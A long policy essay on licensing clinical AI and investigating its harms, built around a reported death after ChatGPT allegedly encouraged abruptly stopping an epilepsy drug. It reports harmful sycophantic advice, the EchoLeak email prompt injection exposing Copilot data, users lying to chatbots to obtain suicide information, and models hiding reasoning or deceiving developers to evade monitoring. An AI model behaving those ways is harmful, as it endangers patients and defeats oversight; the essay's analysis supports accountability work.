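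The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks, according to Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, an article they wrote with Ateev Mehrotra for *JAMA Internal Medicine*. A general-purpose model can interpret a lab result, suggest a dose and answer a patient's questions, so it fits the device rules badly. The article proposes a licence instead. Penn LDI, the health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, reproduces the plan, which would work like this:

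1. An AI system passes national tests for each skill it will use.
2. It goes through a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited hospital.
3. It receives a licence that sets out what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of those tasks to allow on its own premises, and can switch the system off if its results are poor.
5. Every year the system retakes updated tests, and the board reviews its clinical performance.
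6. Digital boards take complaints. They can put a system on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence.

The boards would also keep a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. Patients could look up a model there, which they can't do with their own doctor in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Ideally a new federal board would oversee the scheme, but the FDA could continue to assess systems before launch, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

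A medical board can order a doctor to take a course, but the course may not help. If an AI board ordered a patch, the developer could change the model for every user at once. However, a patched model isn't quite the same as the one that passed the tests, and fixing one fault can cause another. The AI board would have to decide how much testing to repeat after each patch, and yearly testing would be too infrequent.

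The plan also divides liability by autonomy. If a system has a restricted licence or does riskier work, the supervising clinician and the hospital are liable. As it gains autonomy, for example over lower-risk tasks, liability moves to the developer. This seems fair, but it gives developers a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge. A doctor who approves hundreds of outputs a day could be held liable for a model that nobody could realistically supervise at that pace.

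In an editorial printed beside the article, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the plan a "clever thought experiment" and agree that a model's mistakes can resemble a person's lapses of knowledge or judgement. They also think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools. But they argue that somebody would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before launch, so a central regulator would probably remain. They call it a "thorny question" who would take responsibility for the system's decisions and liability for its errors, and they aren't sure that a licensing body could acquire the necessary expertise.

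Investigating a chatbot's harmful advice takes two kinds of expertise. A family doctor can easily judge whether its advice about lamotrigine was bad. Explaining why the model gave that advice takes someone who knows how the developer trained it and set it up, and most of those people work for the developer. A digital board would therefore have far fewer independent experts to draw on than a medical board has.

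Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. As Bergman explained to Penn LDI, a system would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three stages of the US medical licensing exam, then complete a supervised period in the clinic that wanted to use it. Its licence would cover defined tasks in that clinic and expire after a year or two. Bressman, by contrast, no longer considers passing a board-style exam a meaningful benchmark. The supervised period probably matters more than the exam. Bergman thinks clinical risk comes from how an organisation deploys a model, so a good result in one clinic is limited evidence of how the model will do in another.

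### The Cicero Institute's bill

In January 2026 the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Medical Services Act*. The bill would create a new kind of healthcare provider, with a company as the licence holder. The company would have to carry malpractice insurance, appoint a doctor as medical director, and name an official to receive legal papers and certify its reports. Its software would be held to the standard of a reasonable human provider in the same specialty.

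A Board of Autonomous Medical Practice would grant the licences. The state governor would appoint its eleven members: a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist, a psychologist, a hospital representative, an ethicist, a member of the public, and four people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety. The governor could remove any of them at any time without giving a reason, which would leave the board about as exposed to dismissal as the Cyber Safety Review Board was in January 2025.

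On paper, the board's disciplinary powers match those of a medical board. It could take complaints, audit companies, and subpoena documents and witnesses. It could reprimand or fine a company, put it on probation, or restrict, suspend or revoke its licence. Companies would have to report deaths, serious harm and "material" near misses, and keep each version of their software for two years.

The board would have much less freedom to make general rules. Any rule that materially restricted what licensed AI companies could do, or made it materially harder to enter the market, would need a two-thirds vote. The board would also have to show in writing that it had substantial evidence of a risk to patients and that the rule was the least restrictive way to deal with it. With eleven members, a two-thirds vote means eight votes, so the four expert members could block a rule that the other seven supported.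 A rule that loosened restrictions would need only an ordinary majority.

Cicero's reason for the two-thirds vote is that established professions might use the board to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, did this when it drove non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law. But the two-thirds vote would also make it harder to learn from investigations. Suppose the board found that one company's software had told patients to stop epilepsy drugs abruptly, and suspected that its rivals' software did the same. It could discipline the first company by ordinary majority, but it might need eight votes and a file of evidence to require every company to block such advice.

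The bill also favours companies in other ways. If the board took more than 90 days to decide on a complete application (120 if it needed a full ethics review), the company would automatically get a temporary licence once its official swore that it met the requirements. During a trial period of up to two years, the bill would cap what patients could recover for losses such as pain and suffering, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. No other licensing board in the state could discipline the company or restrict the use of its services.

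A second version, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), followed in August. It makes the board advisory, cuts it to nine members and gives the subpoena and disciplinary powers to the director of the state's licensing division. It keeps the two-thirds vote, so the director couldn't adopt a restrictive rule unless six of the nine advisers agreed, and the four members at large could still block one. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group through which state legislators share model bills, has posted this version as a draft, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, which its members still have to vote on.

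Neither version would clearly have covered Bowen Wan's case. The bill exempts software that only advises people about chronic conditions that aren't critical, and ChatGPT could not change her prescription. Her parents' lawyers could argue that coming off an epilepsy drug made her condition critical, but under the bill that depends on what was apparent at the time. A company might therefore not need a licence for software that advises a patient to stop taking lamotrigine, though it would need one for software that renews the prescription automatically.

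### The dispute over Doctronic in Utah

Doctronic, which markets its software as an AI doctor, has one of the agreements that Utah's AI office uses to relax state rules. The office signed it in October 2025, with the consent of the state's licensing division, and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions but can't start a new drug or change a dose.

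The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In a letter dated 20 April, it argued that renewals aren't a clerical task, because each one requires somebody to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and to ask whether the medicine still works. Without those checks, it warned, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The board objected that nobody had consulted it, complained that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety, and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately.

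The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), signed by the directors of the licensing division and the AI office, said that a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Doctors would move to checking renewals soon after the software issued them, and later to checking a random sample, only if this first phase went well. The software had to ask about side effects, interactions and allergies, and pass complicated cases to a doctor. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The directors reminded the board that its role was advisory, denied any financial interest, and invited it to review the data. In a footnote, they added that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

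In a less diplomatic statement to the local radio station KUER, the department called the board's concerns "rooted in misperceptions", according to *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. It also said that state law hadn't required it to consult the board. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had told the AI office's director in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

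An emergency suspension is hard to justify while a doctor approves every renewal, and the letter left out that safeguard. But the board's argument about what a renewal involves applies fully to the later phases, when patients would get the drugs before any doctor had looked at the case. The state's reply also left out the overall conclusions of the professionals who had reviewed the plan. Bressman complains more broadly that companies propose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and study the results afterwards. The AI office replies that it and the licensing division must approve any benchmark.

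The two sides have since moved closer. The board set up a working group on AI, which now meets the office regularly and sees new proposals. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation for the board, the office reported that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with each other, and asked for help evaluating some 40 further proposals. The office's long-term ideas include a licence modelled on a doctor's. The office also tightened its agreement with Doctronic. Originally the whole pilot could advance to the next phase after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. Two drugs have also come off the list. The office doesn't say whether the board's complaints led to these changes.

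In October 2026 Utah added three pilots to the programme that could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). In Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, 11 organisations urge the national federation of medical boards to have its members oppose such systems until their legality and safety have been reviewed. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October, and the office had said it wouldn't renew automatically. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running.

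### Four hard cases for the analogy

A bad answer from a model is more worth investigating than one from a doctor, even if the model is just as safe on average. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations about stopping an epilepsy drug. If a million people have that conversation, a hundred will get dangerous advice. Doctors with the same error rate would give dangerous advice to just as many people, but their errors would have many different causes, and retraining one doctor would do little for the other doctors' patients. The model's hundred errors may all come from a single defect that one change could fix.

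A shared defect also makes suspension harder. Patients of a suspended doctor can usually see another one, but if a board suspends a model that millions of people use, some will go without advice that was mostly good and others will switch to a worse product. The board might have to restrict one kind of answer and leave the rest of the service running, which is closer to a product recall than to striking a doctor off the register.

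Frequent updates also make it hard to decide whether a model is still the same practitioner. The GMC's cases typically take nearly two years to reach a final hearing, and a company that replaced its model every month would have released more than twenty newer versions by then. Treating each version as a new practitioner would let the company clear its record by updating, while treating them all as one could lead the board to restrict a version that no longer has the fault. The best answer is probably to keep the record under the company's name, list the versions beneath it, and require the company to show that the fault is gone from the current version.

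Penn LDI points out that one company may build a model, another may fine-tune it, and others may add plug-ins. In a hypothetical case, a clinic's chatbot gives a patient a dangerously fast schedule for coming off lamotrigine. The plug-in supplied an outdated dose table, the fine-tuning had made the model rely too heavily on plug-ins, and the original model failed to flag the result as dangerous. Each company could say that its part worked as described and blame the others. An AI regulator would need power over all three companies. Otherwise, like the tribunal in the Bawa-Garba case, it could sanction only the one under its authority.

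Users sometimes lie to chatbots. Luca Cella Walker got information about suicide from ChatGPT after giving it a different reason for asking. A doctor whom a patient deceives has usually done nothing wrong if a competent colleague would have believed the same story. That test is too lenient for a chatbot, because a user can try fifty versions of a story in an afternoon, which a patient lying face to face can't do, and then post online whichever one works. Developers know this and can test for common lies before release. An investigator should therefore ask both whether the answer made sense if the story was true and whether the company had reasonable protection against a predictable lie.

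### Who should answer

An investigator could name the model version, the developer, the deployer or an individual engineer.

| Respondent | What it can do after a bad finding | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Nothing by itself, though a regulator can restrict or withdraw it | It can't pay or explain anything, and it may already be gone |
| Developer | Retrain the model for everyone who uses it | It may not know how a deployer set up the system |
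| Deployer | Change the instructions, filters and tools, or switch the system off | It often can't change the weights |
| Named engineer | Explain decisions, and lose a licence if there is one | One person rarely controls the result |

A complaint could name the model version that produced the harmful output, but a company would have to receive the complaint, hire the lawyers and carry out any order. The company would therefore be the respondent in practice. GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT when Wan's parents sued, so an order against that version alone would have changed little for ChatGPT's users.

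A named engineer would be the closest equivalent to a doctor before a tribunal. In 2013, the council that writes the licensing exams for American engineers introduced one for software engineering, though not for this purpose. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019. Most programmers can work without a licence, so they had little reason to sit the exam. A compulsory licence would attract more candidates, but nobody, licensed or not, can check a model's weights and vouch for what it will output. By contrast, an engineer can sign the drawings for a bridge because another engineer can check the calculations.

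Utah holds a different professional responsible. Every prescription in its pilots is issued under a named doctor's licence, even when the software acts under a protocol and the doctor hasn't seen the case. This gives the patient someone to complain about and the licensing division someone to discipline, but it could also make a doctor answer for a fault that only the company can fix. The Cicero bill gives its official a more sensible role, because that person would certify the company's reports and could fairly answer for a false one without being blamed for every output.

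The remaining candidates are the deployer and the developer. The patient usually knows only the deployer, which chose the model, wrote the hidden instructions and can switch the system off. The developer may be the only one able to correct the model itself. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so the choice makes no difference there. But if a hospital's chatbot runs on another company's model and an investigator can name only the hospital, the hospital may change its instructions and add a filter while the same model keeps giving the same advice at other hospitals.

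Utah may soon settle the question based on who controls the system. On 24 November 2026, its AI office posted a draft law for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its output would count as a healthcare provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. This would include the developer and anyone with the "practical ability" to configure or disable the system, which might include the hospital. A patient could recover the full damages from any one of them, leaving them to settle their shares among themselves.

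A disciplinary body could start from the same rule. It would open the case against the deployer, which the patient can identify, and add the developer or a plug-in supplier if the evidence implicated them. It would then need to go further than a court awarding damages, because it would have to direct any order to fix a fault to the company able to fix it.

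## Which events an investigator should take up

An investigator can only take up events it hears about, and reporting laws determine which events companies have to disclose. American laws would leave out Bowen Wan's death. Even with better laws, an investigator would receive far more reports than it could study, so it would also need its own rules for choosing among them.

### What counts as an incident

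The OECD defines an AI incident broadly, as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If an event could have caused harm but didn't, the OECD calls it an "AI hazard". The definition doesn't require companies to report anything.

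The EU's AI Act uses similar categories but sets a higher threshold. A "serious incident" must directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a hospital stay can count as serious harm to health, while breaches of rights count only if they happen on a large scale. The draft also treats harm as indirect if, for example, an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

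California's SB 53 is about catastrophes. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

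California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system (roughly, the company that puts it on the market) must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries). The European Commission's current text of *Article 73* also lets the provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

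Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers almost nothing yet. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the EU in July postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. Even then, a system already on the market will stay exempt until its design changes significantly, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

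A separate European duty has applied since August 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a number of days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing.

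California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. Wei and Heim note that China and South Korea also have reporting laws for general-purpose AI, though China's requires companies to report "illegal content", which is a different concern.

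### Three events

The definitions give very different results when applied to actual and imagined events.

| Event | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident | SB 53 and RAISE: critical safety incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowen Wan's death | Yes, if ChatGPT's advice contributed | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| A dangerous answer that a pharmacist catches | No, a hazard | No | No |
| 100,000 people lose $20 each | Probably | Doubtful | No |

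EconoTimes reports that Wan's parents allege she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none with ChatGPT's encouragement. Nobody has established that this killed her. Under the EU's draft guidance, the test would be whether she would probably have lived if the AI system had not failed, which nobody could settle in ten days. Article 73 sensibly requires a company to report a death as soon as it suspects a link. The guidance excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use", but a company could hardly call a question about medication unexpected.

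Wan lived in Seattle, so European law is of little help to her parents. Article 73 probably wouldn't have covered her death even if she had lived in Lyon and the postponed rules had been in force. The high-risk list covers fields such as recruitment, education and migration, and a general chatbot isn't included merely because people ask it about their medicines. Treating ChatGPT as a medical device wouldn't have helped either, because Article 73 requires reports on medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. Article 55 might have covered the death, because whether it applies depends on how powerful the model is.

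Her death falls outside all four of California's categories. Nobody stole the weights, the model gave bad advice but didn't escape anyone's control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and OpenAI hasn't published how many it used to train GPT-4o.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with arthritis to take his weekly methotrexate tablet every day. When he runs out early and asks for more, the pharmacist recognizes the mistake, which can kill, and stops him. No one is hurt, so no company has to report it, but the chatbot may give the same answer to someone with a full bottle at home. Some public databases would accept a near miss like this. The AI Incident Database, for example, covers "near harm" as well as harm.

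For the third event, suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for claiming a refund, and 100,000 people lose $20 each. The OECD would probably count this as harm to property, because it sets no minimum loss and allows for a series of events. Under the EU's draft guidance, the scale and monetary value of harm affect how serious it is, but the test for property mostly concerns objects too damaged to use. A widespread infringement wouldn't be enough on its own, because the guidance requires it to be a serious incident as well. The total loss is $2 million, about 0.2% of California's threshold for a catastrophe.

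### How cases reach an investigator

Developers, the obvious source of reports, see only part of what happens. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated monitoring: filters that check messages as they pass, slower software that examines the messages those filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. In the study of generative AI cloud services that they cite, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were problems with running the services, and software can detect a service that stops working much more easily than a confident answer that gives the wrong dose. Monitors probably miss a larger share of harmful advice.

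A developer may also see the conversation without learning about the injury. OpenAI could read Wan's messages, but the messages simply stopped. A deployer such as a hospital is more likely to know what happened to the patient. Under the EU's draft guidance, a deployer that can't get an answer from the provider within 24 hours must itself report the incident, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

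People who have been harmed can complain, and they make up most of the GMC's complainants. Wei and Heim cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report problems to a regulator. They also found that some AI developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms didn't always ask what the harm was. SB 53 set up a way for the public to report to the state. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office can act on a complaint before it opens a formal investigation. But users have to realise that the advice was bad before they can complain about it. Wan seems to have trusted ChatGPT to the end, and her parents could complain only after she had died.

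Doctors, police officers and coroners often see the injury first. Wan's doctor didn't know that ChatGPT was involved, so these professionals would have to start asking about chatbots. Adding a line to a hospital form about whether the patient had followed a chatbot's advice would take little effort. They would also need somewhere to send the answer. The coroner in Luca Cella Walker's case had the conversation in front of him but had no investigator to refer it to. Under the European regulation, national authorities that suspect a breach of the AI Act can formally ask the AI Office to look into a company under its supervision, and the office must say within four months whether it will act.

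Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, which harm farm workers and consumers in many places. In the United States, reports of pesticide poisoning come from workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, and pass between several government agencies. Nobody in that chain sees everything, and the same would be true of an equivalent chain for AI.

Some problems become visible only when reports are collected in one place. A poison centre might see nine methotrexate mistakes in a month where a single pharmacist would see one, but deciding whether nine is a lot is hard. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that incidents in the OECD's database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. That could mean more dangerous systems, more users or more journalists writing about AI. In the same article, Sean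 McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, says the government knows how safe flying is per mile. To make a similar calculation for chatbots, an investigator would need to know how many people had asked about methotrexate, which only the companies can count.

### Whether to collect near misses

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wants to require companies to report deaths and other grave events to a national database, while leaving reports of near misses voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce little useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company that reports incidents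 and fixes them has evidence that it acted reasonably.

Her reply works for companies that fix their faults, but if a company reported a fault in March and left it alone until June, the same file would help the other side. Thierer's worry about volume is reasonable for a duty to report every wrong answer, which would overwhelm an investigator, but it is a weak objection to voluntary reports from outsiders. The pharmacist who caught the methotrexate mistake did nothing wrong, so she or he has no reason to hide it and can describe it in five minutes.

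Aviation has collected voluntary reports this way for decades. Wei and Heim call its Aviation Safety Reporting System the "gold standard". The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, handed the system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. Sidhu and colleagues say AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

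Wei and Heim drew their seven dimensions from incident reporting in nine industries where accidents can kill, including nuclear power, aviation and medicine. The last column of the table applies them to an investigator separate from the disciplinary body.

| Dimension | Options | A sensible choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Anyone, to the investigator |
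| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near misses and harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for companies after serious harm, otherwise voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open for companies, confidential for people |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and public disclosure |

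The methotrexate example illustrates the levels of risk. A model's tendency to confuse weekly and daily doses is a hazard, even if nobody ever asks about the drug. When a patient asks, the hazard becomes a situation. If a pharmacist catches the mistake, it is a near miss, and if the patient takes the tablets and falls ill, it is a harm event. Hazards matter too, but a model has so many that developers and outside testers are better placed than an investigator to look for them.

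Confidential reports are usually more useful than anonymous ones because the investigator can contact the reporter again and ask for the transcript. An engineer who fears being identified might still prefer anonymity, and the investigator should accept a report with little detail rather than get none.

The first row of the table conflicts with the fifth. The threat of punishment deters voluntary reports as well as testimony, and Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability. They suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system. Companies could send their compulsory reports to both the investigator and the disciplinary body, while voluntary reports from employees, pharmacists and users would go only to the investigator.

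### Choosing 50 cases from 20,000 reports

An investigator that received 20,000 reports a year and could study 50 of them properly would take up 0.25%. The GMC, which closes most complaints at triage, sent about 7% to investigation in 2025.

Somebody would have to read every report soon after it arrived, because a few would describe dangers that needed urgent action. A language model could do much of this first reading, though preferably not one made by the company the report was about. The investigator could then choose cases by severity, novelty or recurrence, or at random.

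An investigator would do better to rank reports by the harm the output could easily have caused than by outcomes alone, while counting an actual death as strong evidence of danger. Severity is the easiest rule to defend, since a public body that ignored deaths wouldn't last long. But whether bad advice kills someone is partly luck, and a rule based only on outcomes would skip the methotrexate case. It would also include coincidences, because so many people use chatbots that some will die of unrelated causes soon after asking one about their health.

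Choosing events for their novelty directs effort to failures that nobody understands yet. A fiftieth investigation of the same fault teaches little, but somebody still has to check that the company fixed it. Coroners in England kept writing about the same failures in maternity care for a decade, and they would have had to stop under a rule that rewarded only novelty. A report can also look new because its story is unusual, even though the cause is familiar.

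An investigator who selects events by recurrence will pick up small harms that affect many people, such as the missed refunds. This criterion favours problems that users notice and products with many users, and one widely shared news story could generate hundreds of reports about a single event. It is nearly useless for finding rare fatal failures or harmful advice that people are happy to follow.

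A random sample has none of these biases, and it is the only way to find out what the other rules are missing, but a small sample can easily miss a defect. Suppose 1% of the reports, or 200 of them, come from one hidden defect. The chance that ten randomly chosen cases include none of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If staff also gave 400 random reports a short review, reading the transcript and asking the developer a few questions, the chance that neither sample includes one would fall to about 2%. This short review would work much like the GMC's provisional enquiries. Even a large sample of reports cannot reveal harm that nobody reported.

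The investigator could start with 20 cases chosen for severity and 10 for each of the other rules. These numbers are a guess, and the investigator should revise them based on the first year's results. If the random cases repeatedly revealed serious faults that the other rules had missed, the investigator should choose a larger share of cases at random.

### One defect in many conversations

Suppose 300 of the 20,000 reports are about the same chatbot telling people to stop an epilepsy drug abruptly. Investigating each one separately would use up six years of the investigator's capacity. Treating them as one case makes more sense, but it could make a problem that hurt 300 people look like one that hurt a single person. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and when an incident begins and ends.

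The simplest solution is for the investigator to open one case for each suspected defect and count the reports and the people harmed separately. The investigator would also ask the developer how many similar conversations had taken place, since 300 bad answers out of 400 suggest a very different problem from 300 out of ten million. Wan exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT about her health, but she would count as one person harmed.

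An investigator can't be sure at the start that similar answers share a cause. One person may have got bad advice because the chatbot retrieved an outdated leaflet, and another because the model agreed too readily with the user. Bad answers on unrelated subjects may also share a cause. The investigator should therefore group reports provisionally, and split or merge the groups as it learns more. It could study a few conversations from each group in depth, including the worst, a typical one and, if the developer can supply it, one in which the model answered the same question correctly.

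Reporting deadlines need a similar adjustment. A deadline counted from the day a company learns of an incident works well for a death, but the refund mistake might affect 500 people in the first week and 100,000 by the end of the year. The company should have to update its report as the number grows. Otherwise, it could truthfully report the first 500 and never mention the rest.

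## The records an investigator needs

If an investigator chose Bowen Wan's death as one of its 50 cases, it would start with unusually good evidence, because The New York Times obtained every message she exchanged with ChatGPT. But those messages leave out other text the model received and decisions OpenAI's software made, none of which appeared on her screen.

### The minimum record for one reply

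For each reply under investigation, the record should contain at least ten items.

| Item | What it would help to answer in the Wan case |
| --- | --- |
| Full context | Which of her earlier messages did the model receive when it wrote the schedule? |
| Hidden instructions | What had OpenAI told the model to do when someone asks about prescription drugs? |
| Retrieved documents | Did ChatGPT look up lamotrigine, and did the page warn against stopping abruptly? |
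| Memory | Had ChatGPT stored anything from the antidepressant conversations of 2025? |
| Tool calls | Did it run a search or a calculation to produce the schedule, and did either fail? |
| Sampling settings | How much room did the software leave for chance? |
| Version identifier | Which model version wrote this reply, and did a different one write the next? |
| Filter decisions | Did a filter flag the conversation, and what happened then? |
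| Timestamps | Had she already reported possible seizures when ChatGPT encouraged her to continue? |
| Later edits | Did anyone change, delete or regenerate any of the messages? |

The context is hard to reconstruct from a transcript. GPT-4o can take in at most 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, far fewer than three years of messages contain. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the software has to leave some of it out, and the transcript doesn't show which parts. According to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting, Wan asked after stopping the drug whether she should restart it and taper more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. If her descriptions of possible seizures were in the context, the model gave that advice despite a clear warning. If the software had left them out, OpenAI would need to change how it decides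 what to keep.

Timestamps matter for a similar reason. Dupré quotes ChatGPT telling Wan that she "must persevere" even if her speech was slow and she was sleeping badly. That sentence would look much worse if she had reported a possible seizure an hour earlier. Wan wrote in Chinese, and a translator can easily make encouragement sound stronger or weaker than it was, so the record should also keep the original text.

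A ChatGPT user can rewrite an earlier message or ask for a new reply, and the screen then shows one branch of the conversation and hides the others. If Wan had received a warning and regenerated the reply until she got encouragement, an investigator would want to know. That might suggest that the model usually gave good advice, but also that OpenAI had made that advice very easy to get around.

A company can store each message and each set of hidden instructions once and log which ones the software combined for each reply, so it doesn't have to store the whole context again every time.

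### A framework for finding causes

An investigator also needs some idea of what to look for in these records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other industries for tracing an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. Its framework has three categories.

System factors are the parts of an AI system that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, the methods used to adjust the model, hidden instructions, and scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the user, the model and its tools). People often give good ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings can make a model too agreeable. Hidden instructions can cause problems without any training. In May 2025, after a change to its instructions, xAI's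 chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who had only the chats might have blamed the training data.

Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information available in a particular use. Wan wanted to be free of side effects in time for job interviews, which made a fast schedule attractive. A chatbot might also have found a bad web page or failed to open a good one.

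Cognitive errors are faults in how the system handles the task, which Ezell and colleagues divide into four steps. The labels describe behaviour and don't imply that a model thinks like a person. Applied to Wan's symptoms, they might look like this:

- Observation: the model missed her report of a possible seizure.
- Understanding: it picked up the report but treated the symptom as harmless withdrawal, as her parents allege.
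- Decision-making: it recognised the danger and still advised her to continue.
- Action execution: it meant to slow the schedule down but wrote the wrong doses.

These errors need different repairs but are hard to tell apart because they could all produce the same bad advice. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator can check it for false assumptions. GPT-4o doesn't do this, so in Wan's case the investigator would have to compare many replies or test the model. Even when written reasoning is available, it can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

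The categories are best used as a list of hypotheses to test, because they overlap and because even a developer with all the records can struggle to identify a cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o overly agreeable, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why investigators need more than public records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories describe the attack without explaining why it worked. The model may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have told them apart and followed the attacker's anyway. Without the logs, the model's reasoning and a description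 of the fix, outsiders can't tell which happened or judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

The framework separates what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would give the exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed (the number the software uses to generate its "random" choices), basic facts about the tools, and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters, and a log of what changed in each new version. This division makes sense because many people may read a report and few of them need to see a patient's messages.

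### What disappears first

Police who seize a computer can usually study its hard disk months later. A chatbot's reply leaves much less behind. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it vanishes, adapting an "order of volatility" that computer investigators have long used:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds the model's intermediate calculations on specialised chips. The next request may overwrite it.
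2. The assembled context, meaning everything the software actually put in front of the model.
3. Network traffic and tool calls while they are in transit.
4. The working memory of the servers that run the system.
5. Logs of requests, replies and routing (the choice of which model handles a message).
6. The document store that the system searches, which changes as people add and remove documents.
7. Saved records of tool use, and the system's memory of earlier work.
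8. The weights and earlier saved copies of the model.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer used it.

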